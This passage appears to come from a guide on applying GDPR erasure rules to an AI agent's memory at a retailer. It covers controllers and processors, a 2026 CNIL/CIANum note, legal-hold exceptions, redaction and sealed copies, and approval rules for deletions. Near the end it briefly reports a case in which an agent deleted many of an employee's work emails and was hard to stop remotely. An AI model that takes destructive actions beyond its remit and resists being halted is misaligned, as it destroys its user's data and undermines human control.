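The GDPR puts the main responsibility on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which here is the retailer. A vendor that only stores the memory and follows the retailer's instructions is a *processor*. Its duties include keeping the data secure and helping the retailer respond to requests. The customer can send her request to the retailer, which can't refuse by blaming the vendor's software.

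If the vendor uses the memory for its own purposes, such as improving its models, it becomes a controller responsible for that use. The retailer also has to tell anyone it passed the data to, such as the courier, that the data has been erased, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Before buying the product, the retailer should therefore find out whether the vendor can delete old versions, indexes and backups on request, and how long each takes.

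### The French note on agents

In July 2026, CNIL and the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), a French council on AI and digital policy, published a note that applies the GDPR to agents and discusses their memory. The note creates no new duties and concludes that the problem remains unsolved. *La CNIL et le Conseil de l’IA et du numérique publient*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, calls it a "note d'exploration" (exploratory note).

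CNIL and CIANum's *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026) gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The user can't easily tell whether the agent's memory still contains the information, and the agent may go on using it. When several agents are involved, people may also not know which one collected the data, where it went, or which organisation to ask. CNIL and CIANum accept that agents make it harder to sort out who is responsible, but insist that there must still be an identifiable controller.

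CNIL and CIANum suggest giving each agent its own memory, limiting its size, and blocking other agents from it by default. Entries could expire after a set time or be replaced by newer ones. Software could also compare the agents' memories to find outdated or contradictory data. For the retailer, automatic expiry would work well for (c) if it also covered the summaries, but badly for (d), because the entry might expire just before the customers bring their claim. CNIL and CIANum don't discuss what should happen when a person asks for the erasure of data that a court may need as evidence.

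### When the retailer may refuse

The GDPR addresses that conflict, though not specifically for agents. Article 17(3) lets an organisation refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for certain purposes. The two most relevant to an employer are meeting a legal obligation and bringing or defending legal claims. Others include free expression, public health and research.

The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU law or the law of a member state. If the kettle customers sue in an American court, the American duty to preserve evidence doesn't qualify. The retailer would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, whose wording has no such limit.

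Both exceptions cover only data that is *necessary*. A lawsuit about kettles does not justify keeping a record of the illness of a customer who returned a coat. So if the retailer copies the whole memory store to preserve evidence, it must be able to remove individual entries such as (c) from the copy later. Encrypting each entry under its own key would make that easy.

Redaction resolves much of the remaining conflict. The retailer can erase the words about the hospital stay and keep a record that entry 318 existed, that the worker saved it on a certain day, that the software loaded it for one return, and that the privacy team erased it at the customer's request. An auditor can still explain the return. But if the trail holds an ordinary fingerprint of the erased sentence, someone could work out the illness by fingerprinting the same sentence with one common illness after another until one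 matched. The retailer can prevent this if it adds a secret random value to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and destroys that value along with the text.

If the retailer does need the words, it can keep a *sealed copy* of the entry in storage that the AI worker, the refunds team and the search index can't reach, under a key that only the retailer's lawyers hold. This preserves the evidence without letting it influence another refund. Hiding the entry in the live store isn't enough, because a changed setting could bring it back.

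### A request during the lawsuit

Suppose the customer in (c) asks the retailer in September, while the kettle claim is pending, to erase everything about her health. That same day, the privacy team stops the worker from loading (c), the weekly summary and the procedure. This harms nobody, and anyone can reverse it if the request was a mistake.

The lawyers then check whether her order had anything to do with the claim. If it was unrelated, such as an order for a coat, the retailer erases the diagnosis from the live entry, the old versions, the summary, the index, the procedure and the copy made for the lawsuit. If the retailer can't edit its backups, it lets them expire on a fixed date and keeps a list of the erased entries' numbers, so that anyone who restores a backup removes those entries again before using it.

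Suppose she had ordered one of the cracked kettles and is among the people suing. The retailer accepted her late return but refused other customers' late returns, and those customers' lawyers may ask why. "Late return accepted for medical reasons" is enough to explain the difference, so the retailer can probably still erase the word "diabetes", though its lawyers should agree the wording with the other side first. If she also claims that the kettle scalded her and that the burn healed slowly, her diabetes may become relevant. The retailer should then seal the original entry and erase the diagnosis everywhere else.

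In either case, it has to tell her within the month what it has erased, what it has kept and why, and that she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. When the claim and any appeal are over, the lawyers destroy the sealed copy. They should set a date to check, or the copy may remain for years after everyone has forgotten the case.

She might instead need the retailer to keep (c), to prove that she returned the kettle as soon as she left hospital. If the retailer is about to erase it on schedule, Article 18 lets her demand that the retailer keep it for her claim.

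### Who should be able to order a deletion

The person a record describes should be able to request its deletion but not carry it out, because someone has to check who is asking and whether a claim is pending. A small privacy team is better suited to do that than the refunds manager, who may have reason to want certain records gone. The refunds manager can delete wrong lessons such as (b) from the live store, as long as the old version is kept for the period in the retention schedule. The AI worker can tidy its own notes on the same condition, but it shouldn't be able to destroy old versions or sealed copies.

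A second person should approve a deletion that nobody can reverse if it falls into any of these groups:

- it removes an instruction, a safety warning or anything under a legal hold;
- it removes many entries at once, or a whole store;
- the person ordering it appears in the entry or could gain from its disappearance.

The regional manager therefore couldn't erase (d) even with the refunds manager's agreement, since both have an interest in it. The approval should come from a lawyer or someone else outside the refunds team.

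Ordinary erasure requests don't need a second approver. Adding one would reveal the customer's diabetes to another person and use up part of the month allowed for the request. If the retailer still wants a check, it can show the approver the entry's number, type and legal status but not its text.

CNIL and CIANum likewise suggest ranking an agent's possible actions, including changing and deleting data, by risk and requiring human approval for the serious ones. They mention an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails and was hard to stop remotely. On automated decisions, they cite the European court ruling *SCHUFA* for the principle that human involvement must really influence the outcome.

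A waiting period would also help. The software could hide an entry as soon as one person orders its deletion, then destroy it after seven days unless someone objects. The retailer would still have three weeks to answer the customer, and a colleague would have time to notice that the entry is the only record of the regional manager's call.
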